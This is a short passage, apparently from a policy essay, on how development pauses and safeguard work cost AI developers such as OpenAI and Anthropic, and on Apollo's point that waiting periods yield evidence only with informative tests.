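Delays set developers back, which gives them a reason to use exceptions freely. OpenAI says that its pause and the work on its safeguards came at significant cost and held up its research. Pausing cybersecurity tests also meant that Anthropic learned less in the meantime about what its newest models could do. Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a waiting period produces evidence only if testers have informative tests to run.
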